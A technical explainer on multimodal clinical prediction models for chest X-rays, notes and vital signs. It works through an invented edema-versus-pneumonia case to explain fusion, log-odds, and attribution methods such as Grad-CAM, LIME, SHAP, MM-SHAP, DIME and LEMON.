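# Explaining clinical predictions made from images, notes and patient records, and checking the explanations against clinicians' evidence

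## Clinical prediction from several kinds of data, and what explaining it means

Clinical prediction models use data in the medical record to estimate the probability that a patient has a disease or will have a particular outcome. Many use one kind of data, such as a scan or a table of blood results. A multimodal model makes one prediction from two or more kinds of data, called modalities, such as images, free text and tables of measurements. Most multimodal models are neural networks with millions of adjustable weights, and nobody can tell from those weights why the model made a particular prediction. Researchers have developed methods that explain a prediction after the model has made it, and other methods for checking whether the explanation is right.

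In an invented case, a 76-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department short of breath. Her frontal chest radiograph shows hazy white areas low in both lungs, denser on the right, and a somewhat enlarged heart. The doctor who orders it writes "shortness of breath, known heart failure" in the indication note. A nurse records a temperature of 36.8 °C, a heart rate of 104, 26 breaths a minute, an oxygen saturation of 90% and a blood pressure of 165/95. The main possible diagnoses are pulmonary edema, in which a failing heart lets fluid back up into the lungs, and pneumonia, an infection of the lungs. Doctors treat edema with diuretics and pneumonia with antibiotics, so the choice matters within hours.

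### Why the film does not settle it

A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Doctors work through it by asking which conditions each new finding makes more or less likely. Breathlessness has many possible causes. In *Imaging in patients with acute dyspnea*, Milos, Bartha and colleagues (2023) put pneumonia at about 25% of emergency diagnoses in breathless patients, heart failure at about 18% and flare-ups of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) at about 15%.

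Air-filled lung looks dark on a radiograph because X-rays pass through it easily, and whatever replaces the air looks white. Pus and inflammatory cells replace the air in pneumonia, and fluid replaces it in edema. Both produce what radiologists call an opacity, which is where the signs that Milos and colleagues list for the two conditions overlap. Other signs help distinguish them. Edema tends to affect both lungs, often spreading from the center, and to appear with an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. Pneumonia is usually patchier, at least at first. Milos and colleagues rate the film as diagnostic for edema if the signs appear together, but only as "diagnostic in context" for pneumonia.

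Some patients don't follow the pattern. In *Right Upper Lobe Pulmonary Edema Associated With Severe Mitral Regurgitation Mimicking Pneumonia* (2026), Dhakal, Adhikari and colleagues describe a 48-year-old man with an opacity in one lobe of his right lung. His doctors gave him several courses of antibiotics for presumed pneumonia, but his blood tests showed no sign of infection, and he had a badly leaking heart valve. Three months after surgeons replaced the valve, the opacity was gone. Dhakal and colleagues acknowledge that this timing fits edema but does not prove it. About 2% of pulmonary edema cases caused by heart problems are one-sided like this.

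Doctors also disagree when they have much more than an X-ray to work from. In *Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2021), physicians reviewed the whole hospital stay of patients with acute respiratory failure and rated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and COPD were as causes. Reviewers agreed about pneumonia 78% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.47. For heart failure it was 0.48. The two conditions can also occur together, as they did in 82 of the 1,618 patients.

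So the other modalities matter, because the note makes edema more likely and the normal temperature counts against pneumonia, though how strongly is hard to say. In *Acute lower respiratory tract infections*, a study of Danish general practice, the odds of a pneumonia diagnosis were 4.6 times as high with a fever above 38.5 °C, but the study compared pneumonia with acute bronchitis, not edema.

### Combining the modalities

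A multimodal model usually has an encoder for each modality, a part of the network that turns the raw input into a list of numbers, called features or an embedding. The model then has to combine, or fuse, the modalities, and it can do so at different points:

- Early fusion joins the modalities into one long list of numbers before the main model starts to learn from them.
- Intermediate fusion (also called joint fusion) learns an embedding for each modality and combines the embeddings inside the network, so that one modality can change how another is processed.
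- Late fusion trains a separate model for each modality and combines their predictions, for instance as a weighted average.

Papers draw the line between early and joint (or intermediate) fusion in different places. Huang, Pareek and colleagues (2020), in *Fusion of medical imaging and electronic health records using deep learning*, count a model as early fusion even if another network has already extracted the features, and reserve "joint" for models in which the training error flows back into the encoders. *Imaging-anchored multiomics in cardiovascular disease* limits early fusion to raw or lightly processed features. Jabbour and colleagues built a model that joins features from a frozen image network to 326 yes/no features from the health record. It is early fusion on the first definition and closer to intermediate fusion on the second. Readers comparing papers should check how each model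 works rather than rely on the label.

The fusion type affects how hard a prediction is to explain. With late fusion by weighted average, each modality has its own term in the sum, so its contribution is easy to see, but the note cannot change how the model processes the haze on the film. Intermediate fusion allows that, which is closer to how a doctor works, but the film then has no separate term because the effect of the haze depends on what the note contains. Early fusion has a similar problem. Pahud de Mortanges, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Orchestrating explainable artificial intelligence for multimodal and longitudinal data in medical imaging*, observe that joining the data so early makes it hard to tell how much, where and how each modality contributes.

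### From score to probability

Whichever way it fuses its inputs, a typical model ends by computing a score for each diagnosis, which can be any positive or negative number. The score is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. To get the probability back from a score s, the model applies the sigmoid function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose a model gives the invented patient a score of 1.2 for edema and −0.8 for pneumonia, which correspond to probabilities of 77% and 31%. They add up to more than 100% because the model scores each diagnosis separately, as Jabbour and colleagues' model does, and a patient can have both.

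Explanations usually add up contributions on the log-odds scale, because equal steps in probability can represent different amounts of evidence. Adding 1 to a log-odds score of 0 raises the probability from 50% to 73%, while adding 1 to a score of 2 raises it only from 88% to 95%. The evidence is equally strong in both cases because it multiplies the odds by the same factor, about 2.7, but a probability near 100% has less room to rise. On this scale, the Danish odds ratio of 4.6 for fever is a difference of about 1.5 between a patient with fever and an otherwise similar patient without it.

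### CaMCheX, a real model with these inputs

*Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (Sloan, Simpson and Mirmehdi, 2025) presents CaMCheX, a model that uses the three kinds of data the invented patient has: chest films, the indication note and vital signs. One image encoder handles frontal films and another handles films taken from the side. BioBERT, a language model pretrained on biomedical text, encodes the note and the vital signs, which the researchers write out as a line of text ("Temperature: 98.5 Heart rate: 89.0" and so on). A transformer, a type of network in which every part of the input can influence every other part, then combines the embeddings, so this is intermediate fusion. A placeholder replaces a missing note or missing vital signs. The model makes a prediction for each of 26 findings, including edema and pneumonia.

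Sloan and colleagues measured performance partly by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it, so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also trained versions with some of the inputs left out:

| Inputs | AUROC, averaged over 26 findings |
| --- | --- |
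| Vital signs only | 0.580 |
| Indication note only | 0.745 |
| One film | 0.837 |
| All films | 0.859 |
| All films and note | 0.903 |
| All films, note and vital signs | 0.916 |

The full model reached 0.951 for edema and 0.945 for pneumonia.

The model in the second row never receives an image, yet it does much better than chance at predicting what a radiologist will find in the image. Some of this performance comes from real medical information, since known heart failure makes edema more likely. Some of it may come from how the researchers got their labels. An automatic labeler extracted them from the radiologists' reports, and the indication notes come from the same reports. A radiologist who has read "known heart failure" may be more likely to write "edema", in which case the note helps the model partly by predicting the radiologist's wording. The AUROC figures can't separate the two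 effects.

Jabbour and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their labels from physicians' review of the whole stay. Their gains from combining modalities were smaller. For pneumonia, the combined model reached 0.79, against 0.74 for both the X-ray alone and the health record alone. For heart failure, the combined model reached 0.83, against 0.80 for the X-ray and 0.79 for the record. The two studies also differ in many other ways (for example, Jabbour and colleagues used no free text), so the difference in gains does not isolate the effect of labeling.

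None of these figures explains an individual prediction. Vital signs add little on average, but they could determine the prediction for a patient with a temperature of 40 °C. The model's 77% for the invented patient might rest mostly on the film or almost entirely on three words in the note, and her doctor cannot tell which from an average over thousands of patients.

### What counts as an explanation

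*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, distinguishes two ways to make a model explainable. Developers can build the explanation into the model's architecture, or they can apply a separate method after training, without changing the model. The second approach produces post-hoc explanations of the model's predictions.

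The most common form of explanation is attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for how much it raised or lowered the prediction. For an image, software usually draws these numbers as a heatmap, and for text, it highlights words. For measurements, a chart with arrows works well. *Artificial intelligence for detecting acute heart failure on chest CT* contains one for a single patient, in which red arrows mark features that raised the model's score for heart failure, blue arrows mark features that lowered it, and each arrow's length shows the size of the change in log-odds.

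One simple way to get such a number is masking, which means replacing part of the input with neutral filler and running the model again. Suppose an analyst replaces the invented patient's note with empty text and the edema score falls from 1.2 to 0.3. The analyst credits the note with the difference, 0.9, which corresponds to a drop in probability from 77% to 57%. Masking also works on a patch of the film, a single word or one vital sign. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) masks whole modalities, substituting a blank image or empty text and recording how much the output changes. A large change means that the model depends on that modality.

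### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model relied on, and plausible if it agrees with what a clinician would accept as evidence. Lago and colleagues call faithfulness "fidelity". Their example of plausibility is a pneumonia heatmap that highlights the areas of lung where a radiologist would expect to see signs of the disease. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) credits the distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg, who argued that only faithfulness can be evaluated without human judgement.

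Agarwal gives an example of an explanation that is plausible but not faithful. A model predicts pneumonia from a chest film and a clinical note. One explanation method highlights the lung opacity on the film, and another highlights the word "cough" in the note. Clinicians associate both with pneumonia, so the explanation is plausible. In this example, however, the model used only the word, having learned in training that "cough" often appears in the notes of patients with a pneumonia label. The film made no difference to the prediction, and the two highlights don't show this.

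Scaling can make a heatmap highlight an opacity that had little effect on the prediction. Jabbour and colleagues, like many others, normalized each heatmap separately so that the most important regions of that image stand out, and they warn against comparing values across images. If the whole image changes the score by only 0.02 and most of that change comes from the opacity, the opacity will still be the brightest region on the map.

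If replacing the film with a blank image leaves the pneumonia score unchanged, the model was not using the film for this patient, whatever the heatmap looks like.

Doctors need to know whether a prediction came from the X-ray or the note, because they have usually read the note already. A doctor who believes the model found pneumonia on the X-ray will count its prediction as a second, independent piece of evidence. If the model relied only on the word "cough" in the note, the doctor is counting the same evidence twice.

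An explanation can also look wrong to a clinician and still describe the model accurately. Jabbour and colleagues noticed that their model focused on pacemakers when it predicted heart failure. A pacemaker is not a sign of fluid in the lungs, so a radiologist would reject that heatmap as evidence, but it may accurately show what the model does. It is also useful, because it suggests that the model may do badly on heart-failure patients without pacemakers. For COPD, the same model focused on the windpipe, which clinical references on the disease don't emphasize. Jabbour and colleagues point out that a narrowed windpipe can be a marker of severe airflow obstruction, so that explanation may have been medically sound as well.

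### The order of work

To explain the invented patient's 77%, the analyst first attributes the score to regions of the film, words in the note and individual vital signs. Surrogate methods do this by fitting a simple model to imitate the complex one near her case, while Shapley values average an input's added effect over all the orders in which one could reveal the inputs. The analyst next works out how much each modality contributed in total, which is harder if a test is missing, for example because nobody took her temperature, and then tests the explanation against the model. Free-text explanations from a vision-language model (one that takes images and text and answers in text) need the same testing.

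The analyst next compares the explanation with reference evidence, which is the regions, phrases or values that clinicians marked as supporting a diagnosis. If this comparison came first, a good match could lead the analyst to accept an explanation like the one with the opacity and "cough". Experiments then test whether clinicians decide better with the explanation than without it, and the last step is to decide whether to use it on patients.

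## Attributing one prediction to image regions, words and measurements

In most attribution methods, the analyst picks one number that the model outputs, divides the input into units such as image patches and words, and chooses neutral filler to replace masked units. The analyst then runs the model on many masked versions of the input and uses the scores to work out how much each unit contributed. Grad-CAM and attention maps need no masking because they use values from inside the network.

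### Choosing the score

The invented patient's doctor mainly wants to know why the model favors edema over pneumonia, because the choice between diuretics and antibiotics depends on that comparison. The number to explain is therefore the edema score minus the pneumonia score, 1.2 − (−0.8) = 2.0, rather than the edema score alone. A difference of 2.0 means the model's odds of edema are about seven times its odds of pneumonia.

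Suppose an attribution method gives the contributions below. To keep the table short, the analyst masks only the film, the note and the temperature, so the starting score includes the effect of the other vital signs.

| | Edema | Pneumonia | Edema minus pneumonia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting score (film, note and temperature masked) | −2.0 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Film | +1.0 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| Note | +2.0 | +0.1 | +1.9 |
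| Temperature | +0.2 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| Model's score | 1.2 | −0.8 | 2.0 |

A heatmap for edema would show the film's +1.0 as a bright patch over the haze low in the lungs. The same haze adds 0.9 to the pneumonia score, so it barely separates the two diagnoses. Temperature contributes little to the edema score, but it adds 0.8 to the difference between the two scores because a normal temperature lowers the pneumonia score. The doctor's note contributes the most to the difference, 1.9.

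The film's 0.1 could also be the sum of opposite contributions from two regions, for example +0.5 from the enlarged heart and −0.4 from the denser haze on the right. The analyst should therefore map the difference region by region and keep both signs. If the doctor suspects that the patient has both conditions, the two separate columns are more useful than the difference.

The note's 2.0 is much larger than the 0.9 drop in the edema score when the analyst emptied the note in the earlier masking example. The film was still in place in that test, and it supplies some of the same evidence. The 2.0 is an average that also covers versions of the input without the film, where the note has more effect.

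Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, found this kind of cancellation in a model that classifies everyday photographs. They attributed the beagle score minus the English foxhound score to visual features extracted from the network. Several features that strongly raised the beagle score also raised the foxhound score, so their effects partly canceled in the difference. One feature that mattered for recognizing beagles in general favored the foxhound in the comparison. More of the features distinguished beagles from a breed that the model seldom confused with them.

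This happens because of how the last layer computes scores. A typical classifier computes each class's score by multiplying the final embedding by that class's weights. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) subtracts one class's weights from the other's, which gives a single direction in the embedding space. Anything in the embedding at right angles to that direction adds the same amount to both scores, so it can't affect which one is higher. The haze on the invented patient's film adds nearly the same amount to both.

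Subtracting one explanation from another works for methods that are linear in the score, such as Shapley values. Grad-CAM discards negative values and sparse surrogates drop weak units, so with those methods the analyst should subtract the scores first and explain the difference. This takes no extra model runs, because each run gives both scores.

Some classifiers apply a softmax, which makes the probabilities of all the classes add up to 100%, so raising one lowers the others. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) notes that explaining the softmax probability, unlike explaining the raw score, gives a weighted comparison with the other classes. The invented model scores each diagnosis separately, so its edema probability contains no comparison with pneumonia, and the analyst has to build one.

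Developers can also build the comparison into a model. In *DDxBasis*, Huang, McKay and Durr (2026) trained a new classifier on top of a fixed image network. Apart from a constant for each class, the difference between any two diagnoses' scores is exactly the sum of a small set of scales, each contrasting two groups of diagnoses. On chest films, the classifier was 1.0 to 3.1 points less accurate than the best specialized models. Unlike post-hoc methods, it can't explain a model that a hospital already has.

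### Cutting the input into units

An image unit is usually a square patch or a superpixel, which is a group of adjoining pixels that look alike. A text unit can be a word, a phrase or a word fragment that the language model uses. Each measurement is normally its own unit.

Smaller image units show more detail but need more runs of the model, and hiding one small unit may hardly change the score. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) used everyday photographs and divided most of them into 16 patches, so that image and text had similar numbers of units. On a chest film, a patch from a 4 × 4 grid would be roughly 10 cm across and could include part of the heart, some lung and several ribs.

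Grids and superpixels ignore anatomy, so a boundary may run through the haze on the right. Hiding either half then leaves the other visible, and the model may score the film much as before, making both halves look unimportant. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, avoid this with MedFocus, which uses 11 anatomical regions such as the left lung and the outline of the heart. It finds them by mapping a labeled normal film onto the patient's film. MedFocus blacks out each region in turn, as well as preset groups such as both lungs, and reports the region or group whose blacking out most reduces the probability of the model's answer. If none reduces it by more than a quarter, MedFocus reports the whole image.

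The groups matter for edema because hiding one lung leaves the haze in the other, which may be enough for the model to predict it. A region as large as "left lung" doesn't tell a doctor where in the lung the evidence was. MedFocus did much better than 11 existing methods on ImaGenome, the dataset that supplied its regions, but only slightly better on another set of films, VinDr-CXR.

With text, the analyst must also decide which words to mask together. Masking "heart" in "known heart failure" leaves the model with "known failure", so the phrase should be one unit. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives an example in which "no fatigue" is a single item that counts against flu. Masking only the "no" would have reversed the finding. Sloan and colleagues' chest model, CaMCheX, receives vital signs as a line of text, so the analyst should mask each number together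 with its label.

### Choosing the filler

A network can't run with part of its input missing, so the analyst has to fill in whatever is hidden. Ribeiro and colleagues turn superpixels gray. Parcalabescu and Frank set pixels to zero and replace words with the placeholder used for hidden words in language model training.

Every attribution depends on its filler. In the table, the patient's temperature of 36.8 °C lowers the pneumonia score by 0.6. That makes sense if the filler is the average temperature of the training patients, some of whom had fevers. If the analyst fills in 36.8 °C because it is a normal value, masking changes nothing and the contribution is zero. If the analyst fills in 0 °C, as one might fill an image region with black pixels, the model receives a temperature that no living patient could have.

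Unnatural inputs are a problem for every masking method. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes how masked inputs often fall outside the model's training distribution, so the model can misclassify an input that still contains the relevant features. The attributions then partly measure the model's reaction to the filler used for masking. On a chest film, a pale gray block can resemble fluid and a black one can resemble air, so masking may add one sign of disease while removing another. The analyst can check for this by masking random units in many patients' inputs and comparing the predictions with those for the unmasked inputs. The filler is not neutral if the model predicts one diagnosis much more often on the masked inputs.

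Image-generating models can paint in plausible tissue instead, but Xiong and colleagues got a stronger signal from blacking out a box around the region. That signal is not necessarily more accurate, since part of it could come from the black box.

### Grad-CAM and attention maps

Grad-CAM makes a heatmap from the inside of a convolutional network, a common type of image network. The network's last convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, which are coarse grids that each respond to some visual pattern. In the version by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, software computes how much the score y would change with a small change in each cell of each map A. It averages these gradients over the grid to get one weight per map, and then adds up the maps:

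α_k = average over cells (i, j) of ∂y / ∂A_k(i, j)

heatmap = ReLU( Σ_k α_k A_k )

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Grad-CAM takes very little computation because it needs only one run of the model and a partial backward pass. The map had 14 × 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, and each cell would be about 3 cm wide on a chest film. Software enlarges and smooths the map, which makes it look more precise than it is.

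Because of the ReLU, the map leaves out regions that lower the score, so a clear area of lung that counted against pneumonia would look as blank as the background. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) applies the same steps to the difference between two scores, so its map shows which regions favor one class over the other. Computing the difference in both directions gives a map for each diagnosis.

Grad-CAM can reveal a model's faults. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) includes a film that a model wrongly labeled as pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Grad-CAM and the three other methods in the comparison all highlighted the chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. But Grad-CAM covers only the film and gives no number for the note or the vital signs. At most, a nearly blank map hints that the model relied on those other inputs. Herzog, Brändli and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability in mulimodal deep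 transformation models for stroke outcome prediction*, applied Grad-CAM to a model that combined brain scans with clinical data. The maps were often nearly blank for patients with strong clinical predictors, such as a severe stroke on admission.

Attention maps are drawn from the weights inside a transformer. For each piece of the input, these weights set how much information the transformer takes from every other piece, and software can average them and draw them over the film or the note. The weights show where information went, but later layers may not use it. As Agarwal points out, an image region can have high attention even if masking it would leave the prediction unchanged. Beyond the first layer, each position also holds a mixture of information from other positions, so a high weight on one patch may reflect information that came from elsewhere in the image.

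*Attention is not Explanation* (2019) introduced two tests of whether attention weights explain a language model's output. One compares them with other measures of importance, and the other checks whether very different weights would have changed the prediction. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) applied both tests to models that read hospital notes. In its recurrent networks, the average rank correlation between attention and gradient-based importance was only 0.24 to 0.49, depending on the task (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). In a much simpler network, it was 0.55 to 0.89. For one note, replacing the attention weights with very different ones changed the output only from 0.694 to 0.699.

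The second test is weaker evidence than it seems. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) points out that the argument assumes only one explanation can be correct. A model could reach the same output in several ways, so finding another way doesn't prove that the model didn't use this one.

Masking part of an image tests more directly whether a prediction depends on it. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, hid each of 256 patches of a chest film in turn and recorded how far the answer of MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, shifted. Over 474 films, the rank correlation between attention and these shifts was between −0.05 and −0.17, depending on the version of the model, and on another set of films it was about +0.06. Attention was therefore almost useless for finding the patches that affected the answer, though this may not hold for every transformer.

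### LIME and SHAP

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the best-known surrogate method. Ribeiro and colleagues create random masked versions of the input, run the model on each, and fit a linear model that predicts the score from which units were present. Each unit's coefficient is its attribution. They weight each version by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls off, so closer versions count more. They limit the number of units in the linear model so that people can read the result.

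LIME works on any model because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues note two limits. If a model calls photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, hiding superpixels can't reveal the reason, because every superpixel is sepia. The linear surrogate may also fit badly if the model is very non-linear even near the input being explained, but the analyst can measure and report the fit. LIME explains each class separately, and Ribeiro and colleagues fit the surrogate to the probability, so a user who wants a comparison on the log-odds scale has to change the target.

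SHAP also explains a prediction as a sum. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write it as

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_M z_M

where z_i is 1 if unit i is present and 0 if it is hidden, φ_i is the unit's attribution and φ₀ is the score with everything hidden. They set three requirements:

- With all units present, the sum equals the model's score. The columns of the table above have this property.
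- A unit that is absent from the input gets zero.
- If the model changes so that a unit adds at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall.

Shapley values are the only attributions that meet all three. LIME's usual settings don't guarantee this, and its coefficients may not add up to the score.

With M units there are 2^M possible masks, so exact calculation soon becomes impossible. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the values with a weighted linear regression like LIME's, but with a specific weight for a mask that keeps s of the M units:

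weight = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

Here C(M, s) is the number of masks that keep exactly s units. With 10 units, a mask that keeps or hides exactly one unit has a weight of 0.1, which is 70 times the weight of a mask that keeps five. Nearly empty and nearly full inputs get the most weight because the effect of a single unit is easiest to isolate in them. LIME gives high weight only to nearly full inputs.

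Ideally, the score for a masked input would be the model's average output over all patients who share the visible values. Software usually simplifies this by assuming the units are independent and filling the gaps with values from any patient. It may then combine the 76-year-old's film with a healthy 20-year-old's note, which is another source of unnatural inputs.

### MM-SHAP and DIME

LIME and SHAP don't distinguish between modalities, so a patch and a word are just two units. Parcalabescu and Frank designed MM-SHAP to compare modalities. They treat all the patches and words as units in one calculation and estimate the Shapley values from 2p + 1 random masks, where p is the number of units. With 16 patches and 8 words, that is 49 masks out of nearly 17 million. They then add up the sizes of the attributions in each modality, ignoring the signs:

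text share = Σ_text |φ| / ( Σ_text |φ| + Σ_image |φ| )

Ignoring the signs keeps words that raise the score from canceling words that lower it, since the model used both. The share also doesn't depend on whether the prediction was correct, unlike earlier measures based on how much accuracy fell when a modality was removed.

MM-SHAP leaves out how the modalities work together. Lyu, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *DIME*, split a two-modality model into a part that adds up separate effects of each modality and a part that depends on the combination. For inputs x₁ and x₂, with E for an average over other cases:

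separate effects = E over x₁ of M(x₁, x₂) + E over x₂ of M(x₁, x₂) − E over both of M(x₁, x₂)

interaction = M(x₁, x₂) − separate effects

Swapping the invented patient's film and note with another patient's, while keeping the vital signs fixed, shows how the film and note interact. In this example, the edema score is 1.2 with her film and her note, 0.4 with her film and the other note, −0.2 with the other film and her note, and −1.8 with the other film and the other note. The average score is 0.8 with her film, 0.5 with her note and −0.1 overall. Her film therefore raises the score by 0.9 and her note raises it by 0.6, so without an interaction the score would be −0.1 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.4. The actual score is 1.2, so the interaction is −0.2. It is negative because her film and note overlap as evidence, so together they raise the score by less than the sum of their separate effects.

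DIME then runs LIME on each part. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, a photograph shows a glass table with a glass bottle on it, and the question is "What is the table made of?" The separate-effects map for "glass" highlights all the glass objects, but the interaction map highlights only the table, which suggests that the model connected the question to the right object. Ordinary LIME highlighted parts of the table and the bottle. DIME needs more computing time because, with N cases, the calculation uses all N² combinations of image and text. A simple implementation would repeat them for every masked input, so Lyu and colleagues store the N² results and reuse them.

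### LEMON

In *LEMON*, Qin, Sloan and colleagues (2026) fit one surrogate to all the modalities, with a penalty that takes account of each unit's modality. They use LEMON to explain the predictions of CaMCheX, which some of them also built. Suppose the invented patient's film has 40 superpixels, her note has 6 words and her vital signs have 5 fields. The surrogate then has 51 units in three groups.

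1. Draw a random mask z, a list of 51 ones and zeros. Replace every unit that has a zero with filler.
2. Run the model on the masked input and record the score y. Qin and colleagues use the log-odds of one finding, but the analyst can record edema minus pneumonia instead.
3. Repeat N times. Qin and colleagues use N = 800 for questions about photographs.
4. Give each masked input a locality weight.
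5. Fit the surrogate and read off its coefficients.

For the locality weight, LEMON first computes the fraction of units hidden in each modality. A mask might hide 10 of the 40 superpixels, 3 of the 6 words and 1 of the 5 fields, giving 0.25, 0.50 and 0.20. If it simply counted hidden units, losing half the note would look like a small change, 3 units out of 51. LEMON divides each fraction by its interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of its values over all the masks), because fractions of a short note vary more by chance than fractions of a large image. The average of the three results is the distance D, and the weight is

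π = exp(−D² / σ²)

where σ is the median distance. A mask at the median distance gets a weight of 0.37, one at half that distance gets 0.78, and one at twice the distance gets 0.02.

The surrogate predicts the score as β₀ + z·β, with one coefficient in β for each unit. LEMON chooses the coefficients that minimize

(1/2N) Σ_i π_i (y_i − β₀ − z_i·β)² + λ(1 − ρ) Σ_m τ_m ‖β_m‖₂ + λρ ‖β‖₁

The squared error makes the surrogate match the model's scores, especially for inputs close to the original. The group penalty uses ‖β_m‖₂, the square root of the sum of squares of modality m's coefficients, and can set all of them to exactly zero if the modality doesn't improve the fit enough. The last term, the sum of the absolute values of all the coefficients, pushes individual coefficients to zero and leaves a list of units short enough for a doctor to read.

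The setting λ controls the total penalty, and ρ divides it between units and modalities. Qin and colleagues put 90% of the penalty on units for the photograph questions. The factor τ_m grows with the square root of the number of units in the modality, so that 40 superpixels don't have an advantage over 6 words. It is also larger for modalities whose units varied little across the masks. Because penalties shrink coefficients toward zero, LEMON can refit the units with nonzero coefficients using a milder penalty.

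A unit's importance is the absolute value of its coefficient, and the sign shows whether the unit raised or lowered the score. LEMON ranks modalities by ‖β_m‖₂ but computes their reported shares from sums of absolute coefficients, and the two measures can order modalities differently. Suppose 16 superpixels in the film have coefficients of 0.1 each and one phrase in the note has a coefficient of 0.8. The note ranks first because its ‖β_m‖₂ is 0.8 and the film's is 0.4. By absolute values, however, the film has 1.6 out of 2.4, a share of 67%. An analyst who reports a modality share should state which measure it is based on.

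LEMON standardizes the mask columns before fitting, so its coefficients are not contributions in log-odds. Dividing each coefficient by the standard deviation of its column converts it back to the scale of the table. Even then, the total may not match the model's score exactly, because LEMON, like LIME, doesn't require it to.

One of Qin and colleagues' cases resembles the invented patient. CaMCheX gave a probability of 97.7% for edema, and the indication note already contained the word "edema". In LEMON's surrogate, that word had more than 150 times the weight of the next word, and the vital signs had essentially none. (A later section covers how LEMON's image evidence compares with radiologists' markings.)

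LEMON's linear surrogate has no term for interactions, so it can't show that the note changed how the model used the haze. DIME is better for detecting such interactions, but it needs many more runs of the model.

### Overlapping evidence and unstable results

Units often contain overlapping evidence. Suppose either the phrase "known heart failure" or the enlarged heart on the film is enough to raise the edema score by 1, and having both adds nothing more. Masking one at a time gives zero for each, although masking both would lower the score by 1. In a LIME-style surrogate with no penalty, each unit's coefficient depends on how often the other one is hidden. Each gets about 0.5 if the masks hide half the units, but only about 0.1 if they hide a tenth, and a sparse penalty might then remove both. So the analyst should also mask suspected duplicates together, as MedFocus does with the two lungs.

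The same overlap occurs when a model gains a modality. Herzog and colleagues trained stroke models on data from 407 patients. When the model received only brain scans, its maps for poor outcomes highlighted parts of the frontal lobes, whose appearance changes with age. Once the model also received the patient's age as a field, those regions disappeared from the maps. The scans still contained information about age, but the model no longer had to extract it from them. A region missing from a map may therefore still contain medically relevant evidence.

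Random masks also make results vary from run to run. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes sources of uncertainty in fitting LIME that users should not overlook. In *LEMON*, the rank correlation between repeated explanations of the same prediction averaged only 0.6 to 0.7. Qin and colleagues attribute this kind of instability to random masking and to the sparse penalty's unstable choices among correlated units. More realistic filler doesn't necessarily reduce the variation. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) compares 10 explanations for each of 100 images and scores the agreement between their rankings from 0 to 1. Standard LIME scored 0.889, and two versions that filled the masked regions with realistic content scored 0.852 and 0.723.

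Fixing the random seed makes an explanation repeatable but not more accurate, because every run has the same random error. Qin and colleagues suggest using more masks, repeating the whole procedure and reporting the median. The range across runs also matters. If the film's contribution to the difference between the model's outputs for edema and pneumonia (edema minus pneumonia) has a median of 0.1 but ranges from −0.2 to +0.4, the analyst can tell the doctor that the film made little difference, but not which diagnosis it favored.

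## Working out how much each kind of data contributed

The analyst needs a total for each modality to find out how much of the invented patient's 77% came from the film and how much from her doctor's note. One way to get these totals is to add up the attributions of patches and words, as MM-SHAP does. With only three modalities, the analyst can also treat each one as a single unit and run the model on all eight combinations, which requires no random sampling.

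| Shown to the model | Edema score (log-odds) | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | −2.0 | 12% |
| Film | −0.5 | 38% |
| Note | 0.5 | 62% |
| Vital signs | −1.8 | 14% |
| Film and note | 1.0 | 73% |
| Film and vital signs | −0.3 | 43% |
| Note and vital signs | 0.7 | 67% |
| All three | 1.2 | 77% |

To hide a modality here, the analyst replaces it with a placeholder that the model was trained to accept for missing data. The earlier masking example used empty text, and the score without the note was 0.3. Using the placeholder instead changes that score to −0.3.

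### From eight scores to three contributions

An analyst can reveal the three modalities one at a time, in any of six orders, and record how much each one adds to the score.

| Order | Film adds | Note adds | Vital signs add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film, note, vital signs | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Film, vital signs, note | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Vital signs, film, note | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Note, film, vital signs | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
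| Note, vital signs, film | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Vital signs, note, film | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Average | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The film adds 1.5 if it comes before the note and 0.5 if it comes after. The vital signs add 0.2 wherever they come. The averages in the last row are the Shapley values. They add up to 3.2, the whole rise from −2.0 to 1.2.

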